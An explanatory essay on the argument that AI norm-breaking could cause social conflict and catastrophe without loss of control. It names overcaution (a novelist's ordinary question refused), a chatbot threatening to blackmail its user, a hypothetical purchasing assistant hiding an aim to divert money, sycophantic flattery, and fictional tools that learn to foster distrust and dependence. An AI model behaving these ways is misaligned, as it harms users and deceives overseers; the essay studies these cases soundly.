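# Social conflict and destabilisation from AI systems as a route to catastrophe without loss of control

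## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer customers, moderate online forums and advise on policy. People who deal with them expect roughly the restraint they would expect from a person in the same role, but do not always get it. One user of an early version of a leading chatbot reported a message in which it claimed it could blackmail, hack, expose and ruin them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, gives this as an example of unintended output. The developer could still alter or withdraw the chatbot, and a single menacing message does little damage to anyone but its recipient.

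Much of the literature on catastrophic risk from AI deals with systems that escape human control. Social conflict might also contribute to a catastrophe, even while people remain in control of the systems that cause it. Many failures like the chatbot's, none of them disastrous, might set groups of people against one another and leave governments and companies less able to act together on more dangerous systems.

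*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) argues that social conflict and destabilisation from AI systems could lead to catastrophe without loss of control. Its authors are Joel Leibo, Alexander Sasha Vezhnevets, William Cunningham, Sébastien Krier, Manfred Diaz and Simon Osindero. All list Google DeepMind as an affiliation except Diaz, who is at the Canadian research institute Mila. They posted one version on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, on 22 April 2025, and a more academic version on the preprint server arXiv on 8 May. In both, they warn that the opinions are their own and "do not represent the views of Google DeepMind as a whole" or of its wider community of safety researchers.

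The argument is a secondary part of the paper. Leibo and colleagues mainly dispute a belief that they find behind much research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. The belief is that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on one set of values, which AI systems could then follow. Leibo and colleagues expect disagreement to last. They would rather have many AI systems, each fitted to the norms of the community that uses it, under polycentric governance, in which several overlapping centres of authority make decisions. They present instability as a reason to care about these issues. The core of the passage on instability is two sentences long, and neither has a citation.

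Leibo and colleagues write that powerful AI systems that break the norms of their context "can generate significant social instability, erode public trust, and provoke counterproductive regulatory responses". They add that this instability "could hinder" the careful worldwide cooperation on which they think the safe development of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, will depend. Here they claim only that these effects are possible and don't estimate how likely they are. In their abstract they use stronger wording, worrying that one-size-fits-all alignment "will spark resistance, erode trust, and destabilize our institutions". They also give a different cause there. A chatbot that threatens its user breaks norms almost anywhere, whereas a system trained to one uniform standard may do exactly what its makers intended and still offend a community with other standards.

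### The six premises

Spelled out, the reasoning takes six premises. Call the whole the instability argument, though the name is not the authors' own.

1. AI systems will often break the norms of the settings in which they act.
2. These breaches cause social conflict.
3. They also lower public trust, which is people's willingness to rely on AI systems, on their makers or on their overseers.
4. Conflict and distrust provoke counterproductive regulation: regulation that worsens the harm it targets, costs more than it prevents, or makes later and better regulation harder.
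5. Conflict, distrust and counterproductive regulation hinder coordinated governance, meaning rules and restraints on advanced AI that several states or companies adopt together and keep to.
6. Weaker coordination, or the conflict itself, makes a catastrophe more likely.

If all six hold, norm-breaking by AI systems is a risk factor for catastrophe, meaning that it makes a catastrophe more likely but is not itself one. Bengio and colleagues give the example of poor cybersecurity, which makes an AI system easier to steal and misuse.

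Leibo and colleagues take premise 1 for granted in the key passage, which is about systems that already misbehave, but they argue for it elsewhere. They write that an AI system trained only on the norms of one social context will "inevitably" come across as rude, obtuse or even hostile in another, and that current systems often receive only the text of a request, without information about who is asking or why. In their example, a mildly offensive joke may be just what a user wants from an assistant for writing comedy, but it would be unacceptable from one for corporate tech support.

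The word "often" in premise 1 comes partly from an exchange under the LessWrong post. A commenter who expected superhuman AI before 2028, and the end of human control not long afterwards, complained that talk of polite chatbots was missing the point. A co-author of the paper by Leibo and colleagues replied that rudeness and awkwardness are just the common form of a kind of behaviour that happens "all the time, right now, today", and that the possible harm will grow massively as people give AI systems more authority to make decisions. Leibo and colleagues thus treat a bad joke and a far more damaging future decision as the same kind of failure, and a reader who doubts that will find premise 1 true but unimportant.

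Premises 2 and 3 are close to the paper's wording, apart from the "can". Premise 4 is partly a reconstruction. Leibo and colleagues list instability, lost trust and bad regulation as three effects of the same behaviour, and never say that the first two cause the third. The causal link is an addition, though it is the natural reading, since legislators seldom act on AI failures that nobody objects to.

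The scope of premise 5 is unclear. In the paper's claim that "such instability" could hinder a coordinated effort, the phrase may refer to all three effects or to social instability alone. The wider reading is more generous.

They only imply premise 6. If safe development requires a coordinated global effort, whatever hinders that effort makes development less safe, but they do not name a catastrophe or describe how it would come about. Their wish to prevent "violent social instability" gives some support to the idea that conflict might be dangerous in itself. There is more support in an earlier and much longer paper from an overlapping group, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. In it, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) want AI safety to concentrate on keeping the conflicts of diverse societies from "spiraling out of control and threatening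 everyone".

Every premise of the reconstruction is also stronger than its source. Leibo and colleagues claim only that the events described can happen, which is true if they happen once. Because a risk factor must raise the probability of an outcome, the premises here have to describe what tends to happen. The conclusion then holds only if visible failures do more harm than good, and they may do some good, for instance by alerting legislators to a real danger.

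Some of the premises could be false without defeating the argument. If the regulation that follows a scandal turns out well, premise 4 is false, but conflict and distrust might still hinder coordination. Even if conflict over AI never disrupts coordination between states, a violent enough conflict would still be dangerous. Premises 1 and 6, however, are indispensable.

Even so, each added step makes the conclusion less likely. If each of the four steps from a breach to conflict, then to bad regulation, failed coordination and finally catastrophe had an even chance, the whole path would have a chance of one in sixteen. These figures are invented, and one in sixteen would still be alarming for a catastrophe. But the authors warn, in response to other people's arguments about AI risk, that long abstract chains of reasoning become less reliable the further they extend from empirical grounding,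 even when each step looks sound. That warning also applies to the instability argument, so its premises need testing one at a time.

### What the terms mean

An AI system is a trained model together with the components that put it to use, such as a chat interface. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction between a model and a system in their glossary. The distinction matters because a company can build the comedy assistant and the tech-support assistant on one model, and the same joke can break a norm in one system but not in the other. A norm is a standard of behaviour that a large group of people, including strangers, upholds through a conventional pattern of social approval and disapproval. Context-inappropriate behaviour is speech or action by an AI system that breaks the norms of its setting, written or unwritten.

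Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers, users or people in general want it to pursue. Bengio and colleagues call the threatening chatbot misaligned because it produced output that no one intended. Leibo and colleagues prefer to call such a failure context-inappropriate because they doubt that people in general want any one thing. Both descriptions often fit the same event, including this one.

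Power-seeking is an AI system's pursuit of resources, influence or freedom from correction because these serve almost any goal. Self-preservation is the standard example, since a system that has been switched off cannot finish any task. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews published scenarios for loss of control, in which power-seeking and self-preservation figure prominently. There are also formal accounts of why such behaviour might arise, but none of the six premises depends on them. A chatbot can, for example, insult a congregation without seeking power over it. Leibo and colleagues say they do not mean to diminish concern about power-seeking AI, which they would treat together with the concentration of power in human groups.

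Loss of control is harder to define. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) complains that work on the subject often leaves "control" undefined. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), uses the phrase for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition similarly requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Some usage is far looser. *Signals in the Noise* counts a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails as technically a loss-of-control event, and by that standard the threatening chatbot might well be one too. Catastrophe without loss of control would then be close to impossible by definition. The narrower sense, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it, is the useful one.

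Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control. The instability argument requires neither, because at every step up to premise 5 people may be angry, divided and badly governed but still able to correct or withdraw the systems they are quarrelling about.

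Social conflict is open struggle between groups over incompatible interests or values, and it ranges from boycotts and lawsuits to violence. Destabilisation is damage to the institutions that settle such struggles, which leaves them unable to contain conflict. Leibo and colleagues mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. If the couple sues and the baker's supporters organise a boycott in return, that is social conflict. If both sides then accept the court's ruling, the institutions have settled the dispute and there is no destabilisation. They write that disruptive conflict threatens a society mainly where courts, legislatures and habits of compromise falter, not simply because people disagree. They use "instability" for both conflict and destabilisation. Premise 2 covers only conflict, which is easier to establish, but conflict would almost certainly have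 to lead to destabilisation before it could be catastrophic in its own right.

A catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of a large society. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's prospects, through extinction or another outcome that allows no recovery. If a war killed a hundred million people and the survivors rebuilt, it would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. Leibo and colleagues discuss human extinction and accept that the arguments for preventing it are weighty, but they do not say how large a harm they expect from instability. Premise 6 is only a claim of catastrophe. To argue for an existential catastrophe, one would also have to show that the damage could not be undone.

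Loss of control is also different from catastrophe. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for cases in which people can never regain control and yet neither extinction nor catastrophe follows. Under premise 6, catastrophe is also possible while people remain in control of AI. A conflict over AI could turn into a war, or states that failed to agree on restraints could leave a dangerous system within reach of someone who uses it to kill. Failed coordination could also let a company build a system that does escape control. Social conflict would then have helped cause the outcome that the better-known accounts describe, even though nobody had lost control of the AI systems that started the conflict.

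## Context-inappropriate behaviour and how it differs from misalignment

Testing the first premise of the instability argument, that AI systems will often break the norms of their settings, requires a way to tell when a system has broken one. *A theory of appropriateness*, Leibo and colleagues' longer paper of December 2024, supplies most of what such a test needs. The paper is largely about people. Leibo and colleagues argue that groups whose members disagree on fundamental questions manage to live together because they share a sense of what one should and should not do or say in any given setting, which they call appropriateness. Following the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, they suppose that people act as if they had answered three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do in such a situation? They think that people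 seldom work out the consequences of ordinary conduct.

### Conventions, sanctions and norms

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat mainly because others have done so before. English speakers answer the phone with "hello", but another word would work just as well, and if everyone else switched, each speaker would have a reason to switch too. If carpenters copy one another's joints because the joints hold, the pattern is a skill rather than a convention.

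Leibo and colleagues make this precise by imagining that one could edit a person's memories. Let p(a | o, m) be the probability that a person with memories m responds to an observation o with the action a. Now replace every remembered instance of that response with a different one, a′, and call the edited memories m′. In slightly simplified notation, the person is sensitive to convention if

p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m) and p(a | o, m′) < p(a′ | o, m′).

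After the edit, the old response is less likely than before, and less likely than the new one. For example, someone whose every memory of "hello" became a memory of "duck duck duck" would start greeting people with "duck duck duck". The test also works for a language model, because we can rewrite the examples in its prompt and see whether its replies change.

A sanction is an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, and it can be as light as a reminder or as heavy as the loss of a job. In the formal definition, adding disapproval of an action to someone's memories makes that person less likely to take the action, even if the disapproval was directed at somebody else. When someone complains to friends about something a president did, the president probably never hears the complaint, but the friends still learn how the speaker's circle thinks a president should behave.

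Sanctions uphold a norm only when strangers conventionally apply them too. Most people in a town will disapprove of a stranger who drops litter in the park. A family that makes everyone wash their hands on coming home has its own custom, but not a norm in this sense, because the neighbours don't care. Old friends may likewise treat insults as jokes. Leibo and colleagues count such private understandings as part of appropriateness, but concentrate on dealings between strangers and on AI systems that serve as tools. Companion chatbots build up a history with one user, so their exchanges are more like those between old friends.

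A single misfit can also matter to a whole group, because the probability that the group carries out a joint pattern is the product of the probabilities that each member does their part. If each of 100 people does so with a probability of 0.99, the whole pattern succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time. Leibo and colleagues mention a newcomer to the London Underground who disrupts everyone else by stepping onto the tracks. Few customs are that fragile, and a queue usually survives one person who pushes in. But an AI system that joins a forum or a market adds another probability to the product, and many copies of one model may all go wrong together, which the simple product doesn't account for.

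Norms are explicit if the community can state them in standard words, as with laws and proverbs, and implicit if it cannot. Conversational distance is implicit because no community has an agreed wording for the right distance, but it still varies between cultures. In one study the paper cites, Japanese people sat farther apart than Venezuelans when they talked, with Americans in between. Explicit and implicit norms can conflict, as on a road where the posted limit is 65 miles per hour but everybody expects 75. Developers can write an explicit norm such as "don't insult users" into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. To teach the model an implicit norm, they generally have to train it further, which is slower and more expensive, and they have no written rule to check the result against.

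### Five properties of appropriateness

Leibo and colleagues list five properties that any theory of appropriateness should explain, each of which makes it harder to build a well-behaved AI system.

Appropriateness depends on context, including the culture, the situation and the roles of the people present. For example, a man may joke bitterly about his own father, but a friend who agrees too heartily oversteps. Appropriateness is also arbitrary, in that the group could have settled on different rules. Arbitrary rules can still matter to the people who follow them. Religious dissenters once accepted persecution over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three. No system, however intelligent, could work out the right number from general principles, so it would have to learn it from the people who keep the rule.

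People mostly follow such rules automatically and notice breaches just as fast, so a user is likely to take offence at a chatbot's remark before wondering what information it lacked. The rules can also change quickly. In an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues (2018), a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority reached about a quarter of the group. A model that learned from older text may keep following a rule that its users have dropped. Fifth, people uphold appropriateness through sanctions, and what counts as a sanction also varies. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada, missed repeated warnings about her public displays of emotion, so her hosts had to apply stronger and stronger sanctions.

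Arbitrariness is the most debatable of the five. Leibo and colleagues allow that every society may need some norms, such as those against harming fellow members, but they take no position on whether this is true. If it is, a chatbot that threatens to expose and ruin its user has broken a rule that holds nearly everywhere, and an account based on local context explains little about that failure.

### One request, two assistants

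The tech-support and comedy-writing assistants are two apps that run on the same language model. Suppose a user of each types, "My printer died an hour before my boss's presentation. Write something I can send him." The tech-support user wants a short apology and perhaps a suggestion about where else to print the file. The comedy assistant might write an obituary for the printer, with a rude joke about the boss overworking it. If the apps swapped replies, both would fail, because the obituary could get an employee into serious trouble and the apology would be useless to someone writing a sketch.

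The model could have written either reply in either app, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the failure. The difference is the setting, which the user chose by opening one app rather than the other. Leibo and colleagues remark that if someone opened the comedy app and then complained about jokes, one could fairly dismiss the complaint.

An alignment researcher could describe the same failure without any theory of norms. The employee did not want an obituary, the developer did not intend to supply one, and a system that pursued what they wanted would have taken the setting into account. The two descriptions differ when both the user and the developer are content. A user might ask the comedy app for a joke about a religious congregation, enjoy it and post it where the congregation will read it. The system has not gone against the user's or the developer's wishes. It is also not obvious that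 it has behaved inappropriately, because the joke was fine in the app and the user moved it elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues recognise a related difficulty, which is that users of one app may be outraged that another app with different standards exists at all. Customising each system to its own users does not remove that offence.

### Missing context, refusal and blandness

A person who opens a chatbot usually knows who made it, what it is for and why they are using it. The chatbot often has only the text of the request, and may not be able to tell whether one person or a crowd will read the reply. Leibo and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that this forces designers to choose defaults for the least forgiving setting. If the user might be in a quiet library or a lively casino, the system has to talk as though everyone were in the library.

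Leibo and colleagues take some of their evidence from online moderation. They report that Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021) found that automated systems often gave high toxicity scores to posts by drag queens, because the posts contained words that are insults elsewhere but playful or ironic among drag queens. Resende and colleagues (2024) found that posts in African American English were more likely than others to be flagged as offensive. Human moderators showed the same tendency, so the problem is not limited to machines.

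Excessive caution is a failure too, and Leibo and colleagues give it equal weight. Their definitions support this, because a refusal can feel like a sanction to the person who receives it. If a crime novelist asks how a character might hide a body and the chatbot declines, the novelist meets disapproval for a question that is ordinary among novelists. Neutrality can offend in the same way when users think a decent respondent would take a side.

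The case against blandness is weaker. A condolence note that sounds like a corporate helpline may well offend a grieving family, but a dull list of birthday party ideas breaks no norm under the definitions above unless people disapprove of it. Leibo and colleagues fairly complain that bland systems are less useful, but this is relevant to the instability argument only where the blandness insults someone.

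Missing context does not explain every failure either. The threatening chatbot's message would have been unacceptable whatever the facts about the user. In 2016 a group of users deliberately taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to speak offensively. Tay received plenty of feedback from its setting but had no way to determine which users were trustworthy. Context such as age, race and location would often help a system determine what is appropriate, but these data are sensitive, and Leibo and colleagues warn that models which use them can easily learn to discriminate.

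### The dispute over rational convergence

Leibo and colleagues prefer "context-inappropriate" to "misaligned" because they doubt that people would ever agree on one set of values. They call the belief that people would eventually agree the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace with another and still get a consistent geometry. They think one can likewise build a theory of AI safety on the assumption that disagreement lasts.

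Leibo and colleagues' main example of the belief is coherent extrapolated volition, a goal for a very powerful AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in 2004. He defined it as what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", and had developed further together, where those wishes converge. Leibo and colleagues retell his story of religious fundamentalists who are about to finish the first superintelligent AI. The fundamentalists ask how they would feel if an atheist had finished one first. Both sides eventually see the force of the other's arguments, and neither imposes its morality. Leibo and colleagues regard this as an unusually clear statement of an assumption others leave unspoken.

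Leibo and colleagues borrow two further distinctions. The first is the blogger Scott Alexander's contrast between mistake theory, which treats political disagreement as the product of error, and conflict theory, which treats it as a clash of real interests. In the wedding-cake dispute, a mistake theorist expects the baker and the couple to agree after enough reflection, while a conflict theorist expects them still to disagree and looks to the court. Leibo and colleagues side with conflict theory, though without Alexander's emphasis on dominant groups that keep their position by coercion. The second is the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thin morality, a few abstract principles that many cultures may share, and thick morality, the detailed code of one culture. People cannot easily tell which of their own rules are thin, because breaking either kind feels equally wrong. On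 this view, even "prevent human extinction" becomes thick once someone has to decide what to give up for it.

One commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper thought that Leibo and colleagues had misread their opponents. The commenter wrote that it is fine for people to have different values, and that coherent extrapolated volition is about acting where human values already cohere, not imposing coherence where there is none. A co-author replied that particular people judge where values cohere from inside a particular culture, and that the result would look just like an imposition to someone in another culture. The co-author conceded that this objection applies to practical versions of the idea and not to the abstract concept, but added that the abstract concept "doesn't do anything on its own".

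The reply is right that somebody has to choose the questions and interpret the answers. But it goes too far in suggesting that nobody can tell shared values from local ones, because people can compare cultures as well as introspect. *A theory of appropriateness* cites a study of some 40 million decisions about how a driverless car should act in an unavoidable crash. People across the world generally preferred to save humans over animals and more lives over fewer, though the strength of these preferences varied. The reply also applies to Leibo and colleagues' own proposal to let communities adapt AI systems to their norms while the company behind the underlying model keeps "fundamental safety guardrails" in place, because whoever decides which guardrails are fundamental also does so from inside a culture.

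Much alignment research doesn't depend on convergence. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that it usually aims to make an AI agent do what its human principal intends, and a system can do that even if no two principals agree. They also discuss pluralistic alignment, which tries to make one system represent many points of view. They object to it mainly because they would prefer many systems. Another LessWrong commenter observed that most people worried about extinction from AI are trying to give it human goals, not to discover an objective morality. A co-author replied that people who recognise the difference may still assume, without noticing, that the two are equivalent.

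The instability argument depends on very little of this, because its premises are about how people will react to AI systems over the coming years. Someone could believe that humanity would eventually agree on everything after enough calm discussion and still expect unrest soon. The argument only requires deep disagreement to last while people are deciding how to govern advanced AI, and hardly anyone disputes that it will.

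### Hard cases

Appropriate behaviour can be evil, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. They give slavery as an example of a social order whose conduct people once accepted and now find abhorrent. An AI assistant in a slaveholding town would follow local norms by helping to trace a runaway and break them by refusing. Calling behaviour context-inappropriate is therefore a prediction about how a community will react, not a judgement about whether the behaviour is wrong. The prediction can also be one-sided, because it relies on open and widespread disapproval, which enslaved people could rarely express safely.

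A commenter on the LessWrong post by Leibo and colleagues raised the general problem that some practices are atrocities, and that one should push back against communities that cherish them instead of looking for a compromise. The paper's answer is that pluralism does not mean "anything goes". It treats condemnations of war crimes, for instance, as principles that people defend for practical reasons within political systems designed to protect pluralism. This argument gives a liberal democracy grounds for restricting the assistant, but it gives the slaveholding town none.

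Norm-breaking can also be justified even when it causes conflict. In 1955, Rosa Parks broke the rules of a segregated bus system in Montgomery, Alabama, by refusing to give up her seat to a white passenger. Few people now wish she had complied. In *A theory of appropriateness*, one person can disrupt a norm but only collective action can replace it, and a long bus boycott followed Parks's refusal. An AI system is poorly suited to her role, however. Parks herself risked punishment, and others could decide whether to join her. A widely used model could impose the same breach on millions of people at once without any of them making such a decision. Leibo and colleagues note that the value judgements in chatbots' replies will influence what a culture considers appropriate if enough people read them.

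A different problem arises when two communities with opposed norms take part in the same conversation. Suppose an AI system assists at a meeting between two firms. Staff at the first value bluntness, and staff at the second think it shameful to correct a partner in public. Someone asks whether the draft contract is sound, and it isn't. If the system says so plainly, it will humiliate the second firm, but if it only hints at the problem, the first firm will think it dishonest. Leibo and colleagues would look for shared procedures, such as the rules of debate that let members of a legislature work together despite incompatible values. If the firms have a custom of raising such problems in writing afterwards, the system can follow it. If they have no common custom, any reply will break one firm's norms, and Premise 1 is then true whatever the developer does.

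Finally, a system might behave impeccably while pursuing a hidden aim. A purchasing assistant could be courteous, obey every company rule and keep accurate accounts, but be set to divert money once it has enough authority to do so unnoticed. Until then it is misaligned but not context-inappropriate, because it has broken no norm. Leibo and colleagues see an advantage in describing failures without mentioning goals. When a user talks a chatbot into dropping its restrictions, they think it is simpler to say that the chatbot violated a norm than that it learned the wrong goal. That is persuasive when people can see the violation. But the only thing wrong with the purchasing assistant is its goal, and people cannot express disapproval of a goal they have not seen.

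### Whether the concept is too wide

Context-inappropriate behaviour might seem to cover almost everything except hidden aims. The LessWrong co-author said that its possible harms are no smaller in scope than those that other theories of AI safety describe. An AI system that killed people would certainly be breaking a norm. If every harmful failure counts, premise 1 is close to certain, but it means little more than that AI systems will go wrong.

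Some harmful conduct is not context-inappropriate, as the slaveholding town shows, and the same is often true of plain incompetence. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd of the Turkana, herders in Kenya who sometimes raid other groups for cattle. Participants heard stories about a warrior who let down his raiding party and said which punishments they would support. They endorsed punishment significantly more often when the man was a coward than when he merely lacked skill. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that gets a sum wrong has made an error but has not behaved inappropriately, unless perhaps it claimed to have checked its answer.

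Even so, the category ranges from a stale joke to mass killing. The later premises concern only breaches that many people notice and treat as an affront.

### How often it happens

Premise 1 also includes the claim that such breaches happen often, but Leibo and colleagues give no rate for them in the 2025 paper. The moderation studies can't substitute for a rate because they measured how software and people judged human users' posts, which is a different task from conducting a conversation. The drag-queen study is also from 2021, before today's chatbots.

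Some of what Leibo and colleagues write counts against the premise. AI safety researchers once worried about how to make a cleaning robot throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray phones. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model already contains the relevant common sense, so one can just tell it to act like a human janitor. They also expect systems to behave better when developers put more context into the prompt, which requires no retraining. The share of conversations that go wrong may therefore be falling.

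The theory does suggest how to measure that share. Researchers could keep the request fixed and vary the setting, as with the broken printer, and count both needless refusals and offensive replies. Members of the community concerned should judge the responses. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that people judge a text's toxicity more accurately when they share a social identity with its writers. A written quiz on etiquette would not be enough, because it tests explicit norms, and a model could answer every question correctly and still misjudge its tone in conversation.

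A low rate could still produce many breaches. To take invented figures, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day and broke a norm in one of every 100,000 would do so 1,000 times a day. A system can therefore easily break norms "often" if the word refers to the total number of breaches. Researchers would also have to grade the breaches by severity to learn how many could set groups against one another, because a count alone gives an ill-judged joke the same weight as a threat.

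## How inappropriate behaviour can lead to social conflict

Most breaches of norms by AI systems don't cause the social conflict that premise 2 of the instability argument attributes to them. A chatbot usually offends one person in a private conversation, and that person ends it or complains to a friend. A breach can set groups against each other only if other people hear of it, take it as an insult to a group they belong to, and find someone to oppose.

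Inappropriate behaviour by an AI system can lead to social conflict in at least three ways. The system can offend a group directly. If many groups share it, it can suit some of them at the expense of others. It can also slowly damage relations among its users, who may never think of blaming it.

### Direct offence

Suppose a chatbot mocks a religious rite and a believer posts a screenshot of the reply. Thousands of people share it, and a congregation demands an apology. People can't shame a chatbot, so they blame the company that made it. The dispute is then between some customers and the company, and an apology and a software fix will often end it. It becomes a conflict between groups when other people defend the reply, perhaps because they found it funny and regard the fix as censorship.

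Screenshots make such quarrels more likely because people share them without the context. Those who see the reply don't know whether it came from a comedy app, or whether the user spent an hour coaxing the system into it. Many will take offence before anyone can explain this.

Sometimes hardly anyone defends an AI system's output, as with the sexualised images of real women that the chatbot Grok produced around the start of 2026. Such output can greatly harm its victims, but it turns the public against a company rather than turning large parts of the public against each other.

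### Winners and losers

A system can also cause conflict by working as its makers intended. In their 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues observe that every decision about a shared AI system creates "winners", who prefer it, and "losers", who would have preferred something else. They want to avoid both conflict between the losers and everyone else and the losers' alienation. Alienated people may stop complaining, so a company that counts complaints could mistake their silence for satisfaction. Leibo and colleagues therefore think that pleasing a large and powerful majority is not enough, and that the losers also have to remain engaged in society.

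Google's Gemini chatbot caused a dispute of this kind in February 2024. When users asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, some of the results showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Gemini also drew popes and American founding fathers with the wrong race or sex. Google stopped it from generating images of people on 22 February and only began to restore the feature in August. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, said Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the system had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

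The dispute continued after the fault was fixed. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which cites the altered images of popes and founding fathers as an example of the problem. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

Almost everyone, including Google, agreed that the pictures of the soldiers were wrong, and a system that took better account of the historical setting would have avoided the mistake. But when a user asks only for a picture of "a doctor", no further context determines what it should look like. Some people think a varied set of doctors is fair, and others see it as a political message. An order requiring neutrality doesn't remove the disagreement, because somebody still has to decide which pictures are neutral,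 and the people who dislike that decision become the new losers. The case is good evidence that groups will fight over whose norms an AI system follows, although here they fought through newspaper columns and purchasing rules, and nobody was hurt.

People find losing easier to accept if they can leave. Leibo and colleagues point out that many users have left large social networks for smaller ones whose norms suit them better, though many others stay for the larger audience. Someone who dislikes one chatbot can likewise try another, but people who depend on a government office can't switch to a different one.

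In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many to repay sums that ruined them. From 2013 the authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which claims to inspect more closely. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how one of the model's risk factors was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials who inspected the claims saw a high score but no reason for it.

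The model had no further role. Officials followed a harsh reading of the law, which the highest administrative court accepted until 2019, and demanded the whole allowance back over small errors such as a missing signature. Investigators also pursued all the parents at certain childminding agencies together on suspicion of organised fraud. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, legislators and judges, and the government resigned on 15 January 2021. The same rules would have ruined other parents if officials had chosen claims at random, and under lenient rules the parents whom the model selected would have faced unfair inspections but not bankruptcy. The scandal therefore shows that a biased algorithm can contribute to a political crisis, but it is weak evidence that an algorithm can cause one. The model was also a fairly simple classifier, whereas Leibo and colleagues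 write about powerful AI systems.

### Slow damage to relations between people

Conflict might also grow without anyone being insulted. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts the ways AI could harm whole societies according to who is responsible and whether they intended the harm. It illustrates unintended harm with a story called "The Cynical Email Helper".

A company with more than a billion users offers a tool that drafts replies to emails and privately explains each draft to the user. Julia invites a user to a party at eight o'clock. The user is meeting Kevin until half past eight, so the tool drafts a friendly reply asking whether nine would be all right. It also advises the user privately not to mention Kevin, because Julia might be jealous or offended. The tool learns from whether users send its drafts, and they send more of them when the explanation makes them nervous, so it learns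 to warn them more often that other people might take offence. Over several years, many users become secretive, quick to feel insulted and excessively distrustful. The company never intended this, and wishes it had asked users how they felt about their email as well as measuring how much they used the tool.

No single draft in this story breaks a norm. Julia receives a polite reply, and the user is grateful for the advice. The fault lies in what the system has learned to pursue, so "misaligned" describes it better than "context-inappropriate". This is a problem for the instability argument as Leibo and colleagues state it, because the system causes conflict without first behaving inappropriately. The harm is also harder to correct, because nobody complains about a tactful email and friends who fall out blame each other.

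Critch and Russell apply the same idea to institutions in a second story, about software that helps governments negotiate. The software settles small disputes to the satisfaction of the officials involved, but also makes the agreements between their states so complicated that the states cannot manage without it. Trade declines and wars gradually become more frequent. Critch and Russell call it "racketeering" when a system rewarded for being used creates problems that make people rely on it more.

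These stories are fiction, but there is some experimental evidence for a milder version. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users and flatter them, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (a 2025 preprint, published in *Science* in 2026). They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also had participants discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again, so a company that trains its system on user approval has a reason to keep the flattery. The experiments measured intentions after brief conversations and do not show that friendships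 ended. But many people now discuss their quarrels with chatbots, so even small harmful effects could add up.

### Polarisation and flattery

If a chatbot can harden one person's view of a friend, it might also harden a partisan's view of the other party. In 2024, Leibo and colleagues had mainly social media research to draw on. People who use social media more, or see more content from like-minded sources, tend to be more polarised. Showing them the other side doesn't necessarily help. In some experiments it had no effect, and in others the participants became more extreme, which researchers call a backfire effect. For example, Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Twitter users to follow an account that reposted messages from the opposing side, and the Republicans among them became more conservative. One explanation is that partisans respond to hostile arguments by rehearsing their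 own.

Leibo and colleagues were unsure whether chatbots would have similar effects. People take a biased social media feed as evidence of what their friends and allies think. A chatbot provides no such evidence and may seem more like a company spokesman, whom few people take as a political model. Leibo and colleagues were also doubtful about the usual remedy of training chatbots to give neutral answers on divisive questions. They knew of no evidence that it reduced polarisation, and thought it might backfire.

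They worry more about companion chatbots, and retell a journalist's account of a man who began exchanging racist memes with a friend as a joke, came to believe them within about six months, and was then accused of an act of violence. A chatbot that copied the man's tone could as easily have taken the friend's place, and companies have a commercial reason to build such chatbots.

More recently, Steve Rathje and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. On average, brief conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. But people enjoyed the flattering chatbot more and preferred to use it. In an experiment on social media, Tiziano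 Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed the order of posts that about 1,200 users of X saw during the 2024 American election campaign. Over ten days, seeing fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party made people feel about two points warmer towards it on a 100-point scale, and seeing more of them made people colder by about the same amount.

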